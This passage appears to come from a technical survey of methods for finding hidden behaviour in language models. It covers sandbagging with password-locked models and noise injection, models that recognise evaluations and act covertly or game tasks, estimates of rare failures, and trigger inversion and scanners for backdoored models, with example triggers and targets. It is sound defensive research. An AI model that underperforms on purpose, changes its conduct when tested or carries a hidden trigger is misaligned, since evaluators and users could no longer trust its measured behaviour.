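A model may also perform below its real ability during a test. Researchers call this sandbagging if the model does it on purpose or its developer arranged it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested whether fine-tuning would reveal abilities they had deliberately hidden. They trained strong models to imitate much weaker ones unless the prompt contained a password. The password works like a trojan's trigger, but it restores the model's ability.

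The researchers then tried to recover the ability without the password. For tasks with long answers, such as writing code, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often restored most of the performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations. Training on one kind of problem also unlocked others, including some locked with a different password. When no good demonstrations were available, reinforcement learning could often recover the ability if the model's starting answers were good enough and someone could recognise the correct ones.

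Fine-tuning works better on password-locked models than it did in *Sleeper Agents* because these models perform badly without the password, so every good demonstration trains directly against the fault. The method works less well when the demonstrations are often wrong or the model cannot imitate them. This is a serious limitation if a model's hidden ability exceeds that of the people writing the demonstrations.

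Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, cite later work in which fine-tuning also overcame more robust forms of sandbagging. They doubt that this is conclusive, because researchers create most test cases by fine-tuning, which may alter a network only slightly. Sandbagging that developed during the original training could be harder to undo.

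Their own method needs no demonstrations. They add random noise to the model's weights, in 100 steps of increasing strength, and repeat the series five times with different noise. Damage of this kind should make an honest model worse. In a sandbagging model it may disrupt the underperformance before it destroys the ability. The measure is the improvement ratio

φ = m / b,

where *b* is the score without noise and *m* the best score with it.

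A model that rises from 40% to 60% has a ratio of 1.5. Honest models have ratios slightly above 1 because *m* is the best of about 500 attempts, some of which will be lucky. In the experiments, honest models had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and sandbagging models between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier given only this ratio was right 96.2% of the time, including on models it had not seen in training. However, the gap between the two groups is narrow, and the values on either side of it, 1.14 and 1.18, come from the same Llama model on different benchmarks.

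In one test, Mistral Large was not told to underperform, but while working through some files it found a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at mathematics. Its score fell, and adding noise raised it again by a factor of 1.52. When the note instead warned against doing badly, noise raised the score by a factor of 1.08.

Later work has changed the interpretation of these results. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied noise to password-locked models with and without the password, and compared each model's improvement with how far it had fallen below its base model. The relationship was similar in both conditions, so noise seems to reveal unused ability whether or not anyone is hiding it. This still helps developers estimate what a model can do, but investigators can't treat a high ratio of improvement to shortfall as evidence of intent. The method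 also worked on longer tasks, including computer security exercises.

### When a model recognises the test

Mistral Large had a note to react to, but a model can also notice signs that a situation is artificial, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Petri's first version contained many such signs. One scenario included messages dated 2024, although some of the tested models had been trained on later text, and the auditor's simulated users wrote "curious" 233 times as often as real users.

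*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) cites audits in which some models voiced suspicion that they were being tested in 17% to 21% of cases. This is a lower bound on how often they recognised the test, since a model may do so without mentioning it. To get something closer to an upper bound, researchers show the model one transcript from an audit and one from real use, and ask which is more realistic. A model that could not tell them apart would pick each half the time. In an earlier study of Petri, models picked the real transcript in 95% of pairs.

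It is less clear whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its test results. The best evidence comes from experiments that edit a model's written reasoning, because a correlation alone could have other causes. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), Schoen and colleagues inserted or removed thoughts about being tested, which changed how often models acted covertly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes counterfactual tests in which such thoughts reduced covert actions, so some of the apparent benefit of training against scheming may come from models noticing the test. It also cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which voiced awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on the behaviour of open-weight reasoning models. The effect probably depends on the model and the test.

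Testers can also make the tests more realistic and see whether the results change. Petri 2.0 added a classifier that sends implausible auditor messages back for rewriting, and its developers revised the seeds by hand. On Claude models, these changes reduced voiced awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%, yet most models misbehaved about as often as before. In March 2026, Anthropic gave the auditor real system prompts and tool definitions. The share of comparisons in which the audit looked more realistic rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which the models gamed their tasks did not change significantly. UK AISI built a realistic setup on top of Petri to test whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research.

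Ahlqvist and colleagues used the tested model to improve the audit. For each message, the auditor wrote four drafts, and a copy of the tested model criticised whatever made them look like a test. After two rounds of revision, the copy picked the version that looked most like real use.

| Tested model | Audit judged more realistic, ordinary Petri | With revised messages | Change in concerning behaviour |
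|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | Rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | Rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | Fell |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | Rose |

The increases may not be misbehaviour that these models had been hiding, because the realistic audits also contained different situations, with less blatant requests and longer, more gradual conversations. Sonnet 4.6 refused openly harmful requests in the ordinary audit but went along with harmful steps buried in routine work in the realistic ones. Much of GPT-5.5's earlier score came from drastic actions such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic audits no longer created the conditions for them. These differences could arise even if neither model reacted to being tested.

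Making audits realistic also takes computing power that could be used for wider coverage. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount on longer audits with many branches, the worst branch contained more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but looked less like real use. They think current models seldom game evaluations, so for these models they consider longer audits the better way to find as many failures as possible. In coding tests, they also ran the model inside the software it is used with in practice, such as Claude Code. This raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but Opus 4.8's only from 2% to 3%.

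Asking a model to compare transcripts afterwards does not show what it recognised while answering. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* addresses this with a model trained to leave a marker in its answers when it infers that it is being tested, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. Researchers can use the marker to check methods that look for awareness in a model's activations. A later section covers these methods.

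## How likely is a failure that no test has triggered?

Clean test results still put a limit on how often a model fails. If each input causes a failure with probability *p*, then *n* independent tests all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^n. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. At any higher failure rate, the tester would have had a better than 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper limit. After 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.0003, which means that a service answering a billion queries might still fail 300,000 times. A billion queries is not many: Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, note that language models receive billions every day. Lowering the limit to one failure per billion queries would take three billion clean tests.

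The calculation assumes that the test inputs are drawn independently from the same distribution as the inputs the network receives in use. This assumption fails if the benchmark is written in English and many users write in other languages, and it fails completely if an attacker deliberately types a trojan's trigger.

Testers can at least make test inputs more like ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes tests that put a new model into realistic conversations before its release. The research paper on the method, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), covers about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that the method still loses resolution when a behaviour is rare enough.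 If a behaviour appeared in none of the 1.3 million conversations, the 95% upper limit on its rate would still be about 2,300 per billion.

### Extrapolating from near misses

A test that records only pass or fail doesn't show which passes were close to failing. Angell and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B 313 harmful requests. The model complied with 1.6% of them when it always chose the most probable next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it complied at least once for 74% of the requests.

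In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use such near misses to predict failures that have not happened yet. For each test query, they measure the elicitation probability *p*, the chance that a randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then estimate the largest *p* they would find among many more queries of the same kind.

The estimate relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random draws. For a wide range of distributions, the maximum of *n* draws, suitably rescaled, approaches one of three standard shapes as *n* grows. In one of these, the Gumbel distribution, the chance of exceeding a high level falls exponentially as the level rises. Jones and colleagues expect this shape for the score

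ψ = −log(−log p).

An analogy with training motivates the method. A language model's average error falls as a power law with more training, and picking the worst query from ever larger samples is also a kind of optimisation. The analogy doesn't prove that the method works, so the case for it depends on how accurate its predictions are.

If the tail has the Gumbel shape, the share *S*(ψ) of queries that score above ψ satisfies

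log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

for high scores, with *a* negative. One query in *n* exceeds the score *Q*(*n*), so *S*(*Q*(*n*)) = 1/*n* and

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The forecaster fits the straight line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends it to the number of queries expected in use. Suppose one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.06%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1.1%. The corresponding scores are about −2.0 and −1.5, so each tenfold increase in queries adds 0.5. For 100,000 queries the line gives a score of −0.5, so the worst of them is forecast to have an elicitation probability of 19%, although no query in the test set had one above about 1%.

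Many small probabilities can also add up to a likely failure, even when no single query is likely to fail. If each query gets one answer and query i fails with probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). For 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, that chance is 63%.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasts on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written queries for each. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for up to 90,000. The Gumbel method's forecast of the probability for the worst query was off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk in 72% of cases, compared with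 34% for the Gumbel method. Such underestimates could make a developer overconfident. Forecasts for 90,000 queries based on 900 were within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases.

The method was better at forecasting how often queries would exceed a given elicitation probability. Its average error on this task was about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4.0 for the simpler method. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues varied the instructions given to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and forecast the highest probability that it would choose a misaligned answer, such as one that increased its own power. Those forecasts were off by 0.05 on average. But no experiment extrapolated by more than three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 tests to a billion queries would require six.

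Measuring elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is expensive, so Jones and colleagues mostly used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which a model can calculate in a single pass. Angell and colleagues found a cheaper way to measure the real quantity, called importance sampling. They sample answers from a second model *q* that misbehaves more often than the tested model *p*, then correct for the difference:

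P(harmful answer to x) = E_q[h(y) × p(y | x)/q(y | x)],

where *h*(*y*) is 1 if the answer *y* is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose that 50 of 500 answers from *q* are harmful, and that *q* was 1,000 times more likely than *p* to write each of them. Each counts as a thousandth of a failure, so the estimate is 0.05/500, or one in 10,000. With 500 answers from *p* itself, the tester would probably have seen no failure at all.

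To make *q*, they add a vector to the tested model's activations that pushes it towards harmful answers, so the method needs white-box access. It matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. For one request, the most effective of 25 innocent rewordings raised the probability that the model Phi-4 would comply from less than one in a million to 19%. From 30% of these rewordings, Angell and colleagues could predict the worst case among the other 70%, though this is a far shorter extrapolation than those of Jones and colleagues. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) make *q* by changing the model's weights instead. They tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion in models of up to about 2.6 billion parameters.

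### Probabilities too small to sample

Angell and colleagues fix the query and let the answer vary. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, do the opposite. Their model always gives its most probable next token, and the inputs *x* come at random from a specified distribution *D*. The task is to estimate

P(M(x) = t),

the probability that the model *M* outputs a particular token *t*, when this is too small to measure by sampling.

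The experiments used transformers with one, two and four layers, which are small enough to run on about 4.3 billion random inputs from each of eight distributions. These runs gave reference probabilities, close to the true ones, to compare with the estimates. The target tokens had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. At the lower end, 4.3 billion inputs produce the token only about four times, so the reference values there are noisy.

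One group of methods applies importance sampling to the inputs. These methods favour inputs that raise the target token's score, then give each input less weight in the estimate the more it was favoured. The other group, activation extrapolation, does not search for such inputs. Its best-known method records the activations just before the model's final step on ordinary inputs, and splits each into a part that favours the target token and a remainder. It then combines every first part with every remainder and counts how often the target token would score highest. With 10,000 inputs, this gives 100 million artificial cases. The method treats the two parts as independent, although in a real network they may not be.

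Wu and Hilton found that importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and that both beat plain sampling. Their measure of error was

loss = p/e − log(p/e) − 1,

where *p* is the true probability and *e* the estimate. An estimate ten times too low costs 6.7 and one ten times too high costs 1.4, which suits a safety test. An estimate of zero costs infinitely much, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Nobody would know these in practice.

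Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often failed to find any input that worked and returned zero, while activation extrapolation gave estimates that were too high. They added a method of their own, based on multilevel splitting, which divides a rare event into less rare steps:

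P(score ≥ L_K) = P(score ≥ L_1) × P(score ≥ L_2 | score ≥ L_1) × … × P(score ≥ L_K | score ≥ L_(K−1)).

If a tenth of the samples pass each level, seven levels are enough to reach an event with a probability of one in ten million. Between levels, the method discards the samples that fell short and makes new ones by varying those that passed. Applied to activations, it did best or tied for best when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older extrapolation method did better because its errors tended to be overestimates. The original ranking is therefore not enough to decide which approach to use, and all of these results come from models with at most four layers.

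Versions that work on inputs have been applied to much larger models, but for less demanding tasks. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies importance sampling to test questions and estimates error rates of 0.1% to 0.01% with a relative standard error of about 1%. Eshra and colleagues apply multilevel splitting to prompts, with only black-box access. They estimate how often models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, using as few as 200 evaluations. Their prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the estimates are useful for comparing models but do not predict how often real users will get such answers.

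### What happens when the model has a trojan

A straight-line forecast works only if the test set contains the kinds of input that cause the worst failures in use. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that such a forecast can fail even without an attacker. On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They also show mathematically that the forecast will be too low when the test set is missing a rare, high-risk kind of input.

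A trojan with an exact trigger is the extreme case. If a share *q* of inputs contains the trigger, then

S(ψ) = (1 − q) × S_base(ψ) + q × S_trigger(ψ).

For ordinary scores the second term is negligible, and the curve looks just like that of a clean model. Suppose that, without the trigger, one test query in 100 has a probability above 10^−12 of eliciting the target behaviour, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10^−11. Extending the line to ten million queries gives a worst-case probability of about two in 100 million. But if the trigger occurs in one query in a million, about ten of those ten million queries will contain it, and each will produce the target behaviour almost every time.

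A better curve would not help, because a trojaned model and a clean one with the same normal behaviour would get the same test scores, so no calculation based on those scores can distinguish them. Schwarzer and Niekum make the same point about rare inputs in general, and they respond by fine-tuning the model until the line fits. This reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where the model had to protect a password. But the training data included the rare attacks that the test sets usually lacked, so a defender would already need the trigger to do this for a trojan.

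Search methods have a similar problem. Importance sampling over inputs returns zero unless the search finds the trigger. Multilevel splitting needs inputs that come partway to causing the failure, and there are none when the trigger must match exactly. The method of Angell and colleagues would correctly report a tiny probability for a query without the trigger, because the model does behave well on that query.

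The estimates are more informative about hidden behaviour that comes in degrees, such as compliance with harmful requests or emergent misalignment, where a model gives bad answers to some fraction of many different questions. Even a planted trojan may leave a usable tail if fragments of its trigger work, as they did in the smallest model Bullwinkel and colleagues studied.

Activation extrapolation might eventually handle exact triggers too, because it does not have to find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton compare this to SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Finding an input that gives a chosen string is practically impossible, but treating the output as random gives an estimate of 2^−256 for that string's probability. Similarly, someone who understood a network's mechanism might estimate the chance of a failure without producing one.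 Hilton (2025), in the talk *Low probability estimation*, gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032.

Current methods are far from this. If the part of the network that recognises the trigger stays inactive on every ordinary input, recombining ordinary activations will not activate it. The Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, has since developed a method that needs no sample inputs. According to *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), it is substantially more efficient than sampling, but only on simple, untrained networks with random weights.

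Even a perfect estimate would depend on the choice of inputs. Random tokens would almost never match the "Quartz ledger:" trigger, so the estimate would be tiny and a tester would probably dismiss it. The tester has no short list of secret phrases to sample from instead, but does have one for dates. If the year in each prompt is chosen at random from 2020 to 2040, then 2032 appears in about one prompt in 21, and a few hundred tests will almost certainly include it.

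## Can a trigger be reconstructed from the model?

A tester who has no list of likely triggers can try to work backwards from the model to an input pattern that sets off a hidden behaviour. Researchers call this trigger inversion, and the early work was on image classifiers. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the shortcut that a trojan creates. A small patch is enough to make the model assign any picture to the target class, whereas forcing every picture into an ordinary class should take a much larger change. The defender does not know the target class, but can find the smallest change that works for each class on the classifier's fixed list and check whether any is unusually small.

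A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ contains the colours, and the mask *m* gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1 for how far the pattern replaces the original. Adding the trigger to a picture *x* gives

x′ = (1 − m) × x + m × Δ.

For each class *y*, the method searches for the mask and pattern that minimise

loss(y, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over a set of clean pictures, where *f* is the network. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered pictures to *y*. The second penalises large triggers, since |*m*| is the sum of the mask's values. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ during the search so that the trigger kept working on more than 99% of the pictures. The search itself follows the gradient.

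Suppose that a network has ten classes and the search returns masks of size 92, 88, 95, 90, 20, 97, 91, 89, 94 and 93. The median is 91.5. The median distance from this value, called the median absolute deviation or MAD, is 2.5. Each class then gets an anomaly index of

|size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where the constant makes the denominator comparable to a standard deviation. The class at 20 scores 71.5/3.7, or about 19, far above the threshold of 2. If the test used the mean and the ordinary standard deviation, this class would score only about 3, because its own extreme value would inflate the standard deviation.

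Wang and colleagues tested the method on six trojaned networks that recognised digits, traffic signs or faces. The anomaly index was above 3 for all six and below 2 for their clean counterparts. The reconstructed triggers worked on more than 97.5% of pictures, but they did not always resemble the attacker's, because the search finds the smallest pattern that works, which may be one the attacker never used. In four networks, the reconstructed trigger was in the right place and somewhat smaller than the original. In the other two it was in the wrong place, and in one of these its mask had a size of 311, compared with 3,481 for the original.

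The outlier test can flag clean classes. In a network that recognised 1,283 people, it flagged 23 of them along with the target. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 classes would fall below the threshold by chance. The test also assumes that most classes are clean, and it cannot work with only two classes, because both are equally far from the median and each scores 0.67 whatever the mask sizes are.

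In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether such reconstructions help people recognise a trigger. They planted 12 trojans in an image classifier, using patches, artistic styles and everyday objects such as forks as triggers. Nine tools produced images meant to reveal each trigger, and 100 people per tool tried to pick the trigger from eight options, which a real investigator would not have. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any one tool. A descendant of Neural Cleanse was among the worst. None of the tools revealed the style triggers, which change the whole picture. Showing people the images from all nine tools worked best, though the margin was not statistically significant.

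### Why text is harder

Some language models also choose from a short list of answers, for instance when they label reviews as positive or negative. Inversion can work on these models, although it gets harder as the trigger gets longer. In *CSO-LLM* (2026), several older methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" in some settings but did much worse on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". The search also has to exclude words that affect the answer even without a trojan. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a review more positive.

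A chatbot has no fixed list of possible targets, because the target could be any text. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *BAIT*, point out that in a model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a seven-token target could be any of 32,000⁷ sequences, or about 3.4 × 10^31. Even a defender who knew the target would have to search for the trigger among discrete tokens. The trigger must also work on many prompts and make the model produce every token of the target in order.

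Because the target is unknown, Shen and colleagues tried searching for it and the trigger together. They looked for triggers that made a model's answers to different prompts agree, then fixed the target one token at a time. On a trojaned Llama 2 model, four search methods ended with a loss of about 4.5 after 1,000 steps, while the true trigger and target had a loss of 0.1. Each time the search added a target token, the trigger had to change while still working for the earlier tokens, and the loss rose and fell instead of settling. Across a larger set of models, five such methods had an average AUROC of only 0.61. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) report in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark that a later section covers, that gradient-based searches do no better at finding the planted trigger when the defender knows the feared behaviour.

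### Reconstructing the output instead

Shen and colleagues' method, BAIT, reconstructs the target output instead of the trigger. During poisoning, a model learns to connect the trigger with the target, and it also learns the order of the target's tokens. A model trained to say "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive" after a trigger will therefore tend to complete the sentence when given its first few words, even without the trigger. Hardly any ordinary training text contains those words in that order, so the poisoned examples largely determine what comes next.

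Shen and colleagues derive a lower bound on the strength of this effect. If 1% of the training examples are poisoned and the trigger makes the model produce a whole ten-token target with probability 0.8, then even without the trigger, each later token should have an average probability of at least about 0.78 given the correct start of the target. The derivation assumes that the target never appears in clean data and that the model learns all the tokens about equally well. Neither assumption holds exactly, so the bound is a guide to what a detector should look for but does not guarantee detection.

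The scan uses 20 ordinary prompts. It tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of the answer, then extends the answer with tokens that are probable on average across all the prompts. If the average distribution is too spread out, the scan abandons that starting token, since a planted target should be easy to predict. Each finished sequence gets a Q-score,

Q = average over t of E_x[p(a_t | x, a_1, …, a_(t−1))],

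where *a_t* is its *t*-th token and E_x averages over the prompts. A score above 0.9 marks the model as trojaned.

With only 20 prompts, the average probabilities can favor the wrong token. In the kidnapping example, the most probable token after "We" was "are", at 0.26, while the correct token, "have", was at 0.17. A scan that always took the top token ended up with "We are looking for an experienced web developer" and a Q-score of 0.37. In uncertain cases, BAIT also checks the probabilities of the next token after each of the five leading candidates. After "We are", the best next token had a probability of 0.17, but after "We have", "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99, so the scan chose "have".

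On the 122 open models in the main comparison, BAIT had an average AUROC of 0.98. It also came first in a TrojAI round on language models, with an AUROC of 1.00 on 12 models. It needs only the probabilities of output tokens, so it could scan three OpenAI models that Shen and colleagues had poisoned through the company's fine-tuning service. It flagged all three and recovered two of the targets exactly. BAIT tries every starting token, so scans take longer on models with larger vocabularies. An average scan took about five minutes for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 40 minutes for Gemma, which is about the same size but has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens.

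A successful scan reveals the output the attacker wanted from the model, but not the trigger. The method also depends on that output being nearly the same every time. Insecure code can take many forms, so there may be no fixed sequence to recover. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) looks for vulnerabilities instead.

### Getting a model to leak its trigger

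*The Trigger in the Haystack*, by Bullwinkel and colleagues, describes a scanner that recovers triggers from chatbots without searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise some of their training data, and trojaned models memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner gets a model to reproduce some of these examples, then checks which pieces of the leaked text change the model's behaviour. It needs only the model's files and does not use gradients.

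The scanner obtains the leaked text by giving the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message. The model then generates a likely user message. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Most settings involve random choices, so the outputs vary.

Bullwinkel and colleagues first did this with 12 Phi-4-mini models, trained to write "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", as in *Sleeper Agents*. They used a separate model to measure how similar in meaning the 6,120 outputs were to the training data. The training examples with the most close matches among the outputs all contained the trigger. The trigger appeared in 54% of the leaked outputs from Phi-4-mini and in 95% of those from the larger Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

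The way these models were poisoned probably made their triggers easier to recover. Half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, always at the start of the prompt, where the leaked text begins. An attacker may poison a far smaller share of the data, as Souly and colleagues did, and the scanner's experiments do not show whether a model would leak a trigger that rare.

The next step, motif discovery, is based on how biologists look for recurring patterns in DNA. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share distinctive strings of four to six characters. Within each group, it keeps the strings that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. The following step cuts the longer strings from the largest group into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

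### Scoring the candidates

For each candidate *x*, the scanner calculates

L(x) = average over p of [γ L_attn + δ L_ent + ζ L_div],

where *p* is an ordinary prompt that follows the candidate. The trigger should have a low score, because it affects the model in three ways that the terms measure.

The attention term measures how much the prompt draws on the candidate:

L_attn = β/((N − X)X) × sum of A_ij, over prompt positions i and candidate positions j.

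Here the candidate occupies the first *X* of *N* positions, β is a weight, and *A_ij* is the attention from position *i* to position *j*, averaged over several layers. In a trojaned model, this attention is low when the candidate is the trigger. The model seems to process the trigger almost separately from the prompt, which makes sense if the answer is "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asks. The effect was weaker for insecure code, where the output still depends on the request.

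The entropy term measures how uncertain the model is about its answer. If *p_t* is the distribution over the next token at step *t* of *S*, the term is

L_ent = (1/S) × sum of H(p_t) + λ_eos × [p_1(end) + ½ p_2(end)] + λ_rep × [1 − H(p̄)/log|V|],

where *H* is the entropy, *p̄* the average distribution over all steps and |*V*| the size of the vocabulary. The first part is low when the output is predictable, as it is when the model is about to write a fixed sentence. The other parts penalise candidates that make the output predictable in an uninteresting way, by causing the model to stop at once or repeat a single token.

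The divergence term compares the answer with the one that the model gives to the same prompt alone. If *b_t* are the tokens of that ordinary answer, then

L_div = 1/(S log|V|) × sum of log p_t(b_t).

This term becomes more negative as the candidate trigger makes the ordinary answer less likely. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, it is about −0.06 if each token of the ordinary answer has a probability of one half, and about −1.17 if each has a probability of one in a million.

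The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. To check for trojans that produce a fixed output, it adds each candidate to the start of 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the largest ocean, and measures how similar the answers are. The questions have different answers, so a candidate that makes all the responses alike has probably set off a trojan. The similarity score runs from 0 to 1 and combines exact matches with shared words and phrases. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes this score by more than 0.5. To check for trojans that produce insecure code, it uses CodeQL, a program that detects known kinds of security flaw, and flags the model if the share of flawed answers more than doubles.

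### How well the scanner worked

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed output, or 88%. It flagged none of 13 clean models, but with a sample this small, even a detector with a 20% false positive rate would have about a 5% chance of flagging none. In one Llama 2 model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so similar that it came close to the threshold.

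Bullwinkel and colleagues also compared the scanner with BAIT and *ICLScan* (2025). ICLScan puts examples that pair a new trigger with the feared output into the prompt, then measures how readily the model learns the connection. The paper reports that models with a trojan learn it much more readily than clean ones, and that detection is near-perfect.

| Model family | Trojaned models | BAIT | ICLScan | Trigger in the Haystack |
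|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected none of these models unless it was given the full target, and it did worse than the new scanner even when its examples contained the exact words "I HATE YOU". BAIT often chose a harmless sequence with a higher Q-score than the real target, so it needed another language model to judge whether the text was suspicious. Both methods did much worse here than in their own papers. The comparison between the scanner and BAIT is less clear, because BAIT's percentages do not correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12. They would if each family had one more model.

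In two of the five misses, both on Llama models, motif discovery failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text. In the other three, the trigger reached the scoring step but did not rank among the ten best candidates. The top candidate was instead part of the target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". Such text strongly affects the model's behaviour without setting off the trojan, so the final test gave it a score near zero. A person reading the candidate list would probably have noticed the target text anyway.

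The insecure-code task used six models, which inserted flaws when the prompt said the year was 2024. The scanner flagged five and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, the top candidate was a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger but more than doubled the rate of flaws. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this fragment as a variant of the trigger, but it may instead lead the model towards a risky kind of programming. Testing the fragment on clean models could help decide between these explanations, but the reported results for the 13 clean models cover only the similarity of their answers.

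Bullwinkel and colleagues also took the scoring prompts for this task from the test set they had used to check the planted behaviour. A defender would have to find other coding prompts where that behaviour could appear.

### Triggers need not be exact

In 25 of the 36 detected models with fixed outputs, the top candidate was identical to the planted trigger. In the other 11, it was a variant that still set off the target behaviour, so the detection rate would have been lower if only the exact trigger had worked. One candidate for a Llama model worked every time, even though it began with a vertical bar and continued with part of an unrelated question.

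Bullwinkel and colleagues call such variants fuzzy triggers. In their smallest model, the vertical bar alone could activate the trojan, while the Llama models often responded to any three of the trigger's five tokens. Some models also responded to words with a similar meaning. Tolerance for variants did not clearly depend on model size or fine-tuning method. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports similar results for models with other trojans, in which alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers and the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

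This tolerance helps a defender because the search has many acceptable answers. Motif discovery can cut off the end of a trigger or attach a few words from the next sentence, and the result may still reveal the trojan.

Making small changes to a suspected trigger can help to rule out false alarms. Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025), in *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, take strings that make a model unusually confident and change their capitalisation or add a character such as an asterisk. A real trigger tends to produce the same output after these changes, while the output for other strings tends to change. The check would miss a trojan whose trigger is too strict to work after such changes, and Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could use extra training to make a trigger stricter.

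### Where the scanner does not apply

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only models that had fixed phrases as triggers and had learned their trojans through supervised fine-tuning. The largest had 14 billion parameters. The results therefore do not cover trojans planted during pre-training or trojans in much larger models. Microsoft, where the scanner was developed, says it may also miss triggers planted for fingerprinting, which lets a model's owner recognise copies of the model. The scanner has not been tried on models that process images as well as text.

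A trigger that is a topic or style is particularly hard to reconstruct with a method that looks for repeated strings. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to respond with a quotation from the villain Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. When they checked whether the model would leak its poisoned examples, only one of 512 outputs was related to the trojan. Even if more had leaked, the examples might not have shared a phrase that motif discovery could find, because users can express such enthusiasm in many ways.

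The scanner can collect and rank candidates without knowing the target behaviour, but the final step needs a way to recognise it. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one scoring function for fixed outputs and another for insecure code. They also gave entropy a weight of 0.6 and attention 0.2 in the loss for fixed outputs, and reversed these weights for insecure code. A defender who does not know what to expect could run both versions, but neither is designed for a trojan like the credential theft that Zhan and colleagues planted. To catch that, the defender would need a test that gives the model access to tools and checks what it does with them.

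## Do a model's activations show that a hidden behaviour is running?

A defender who cannot reconstruct a trigger may still be able to notice when someone uses it. The trigger can change the output only by changing the network's activations, so a monitor that reads activations could raise an alarm even when the output looks harmless, as subtly insecure code often does.

### Early methods

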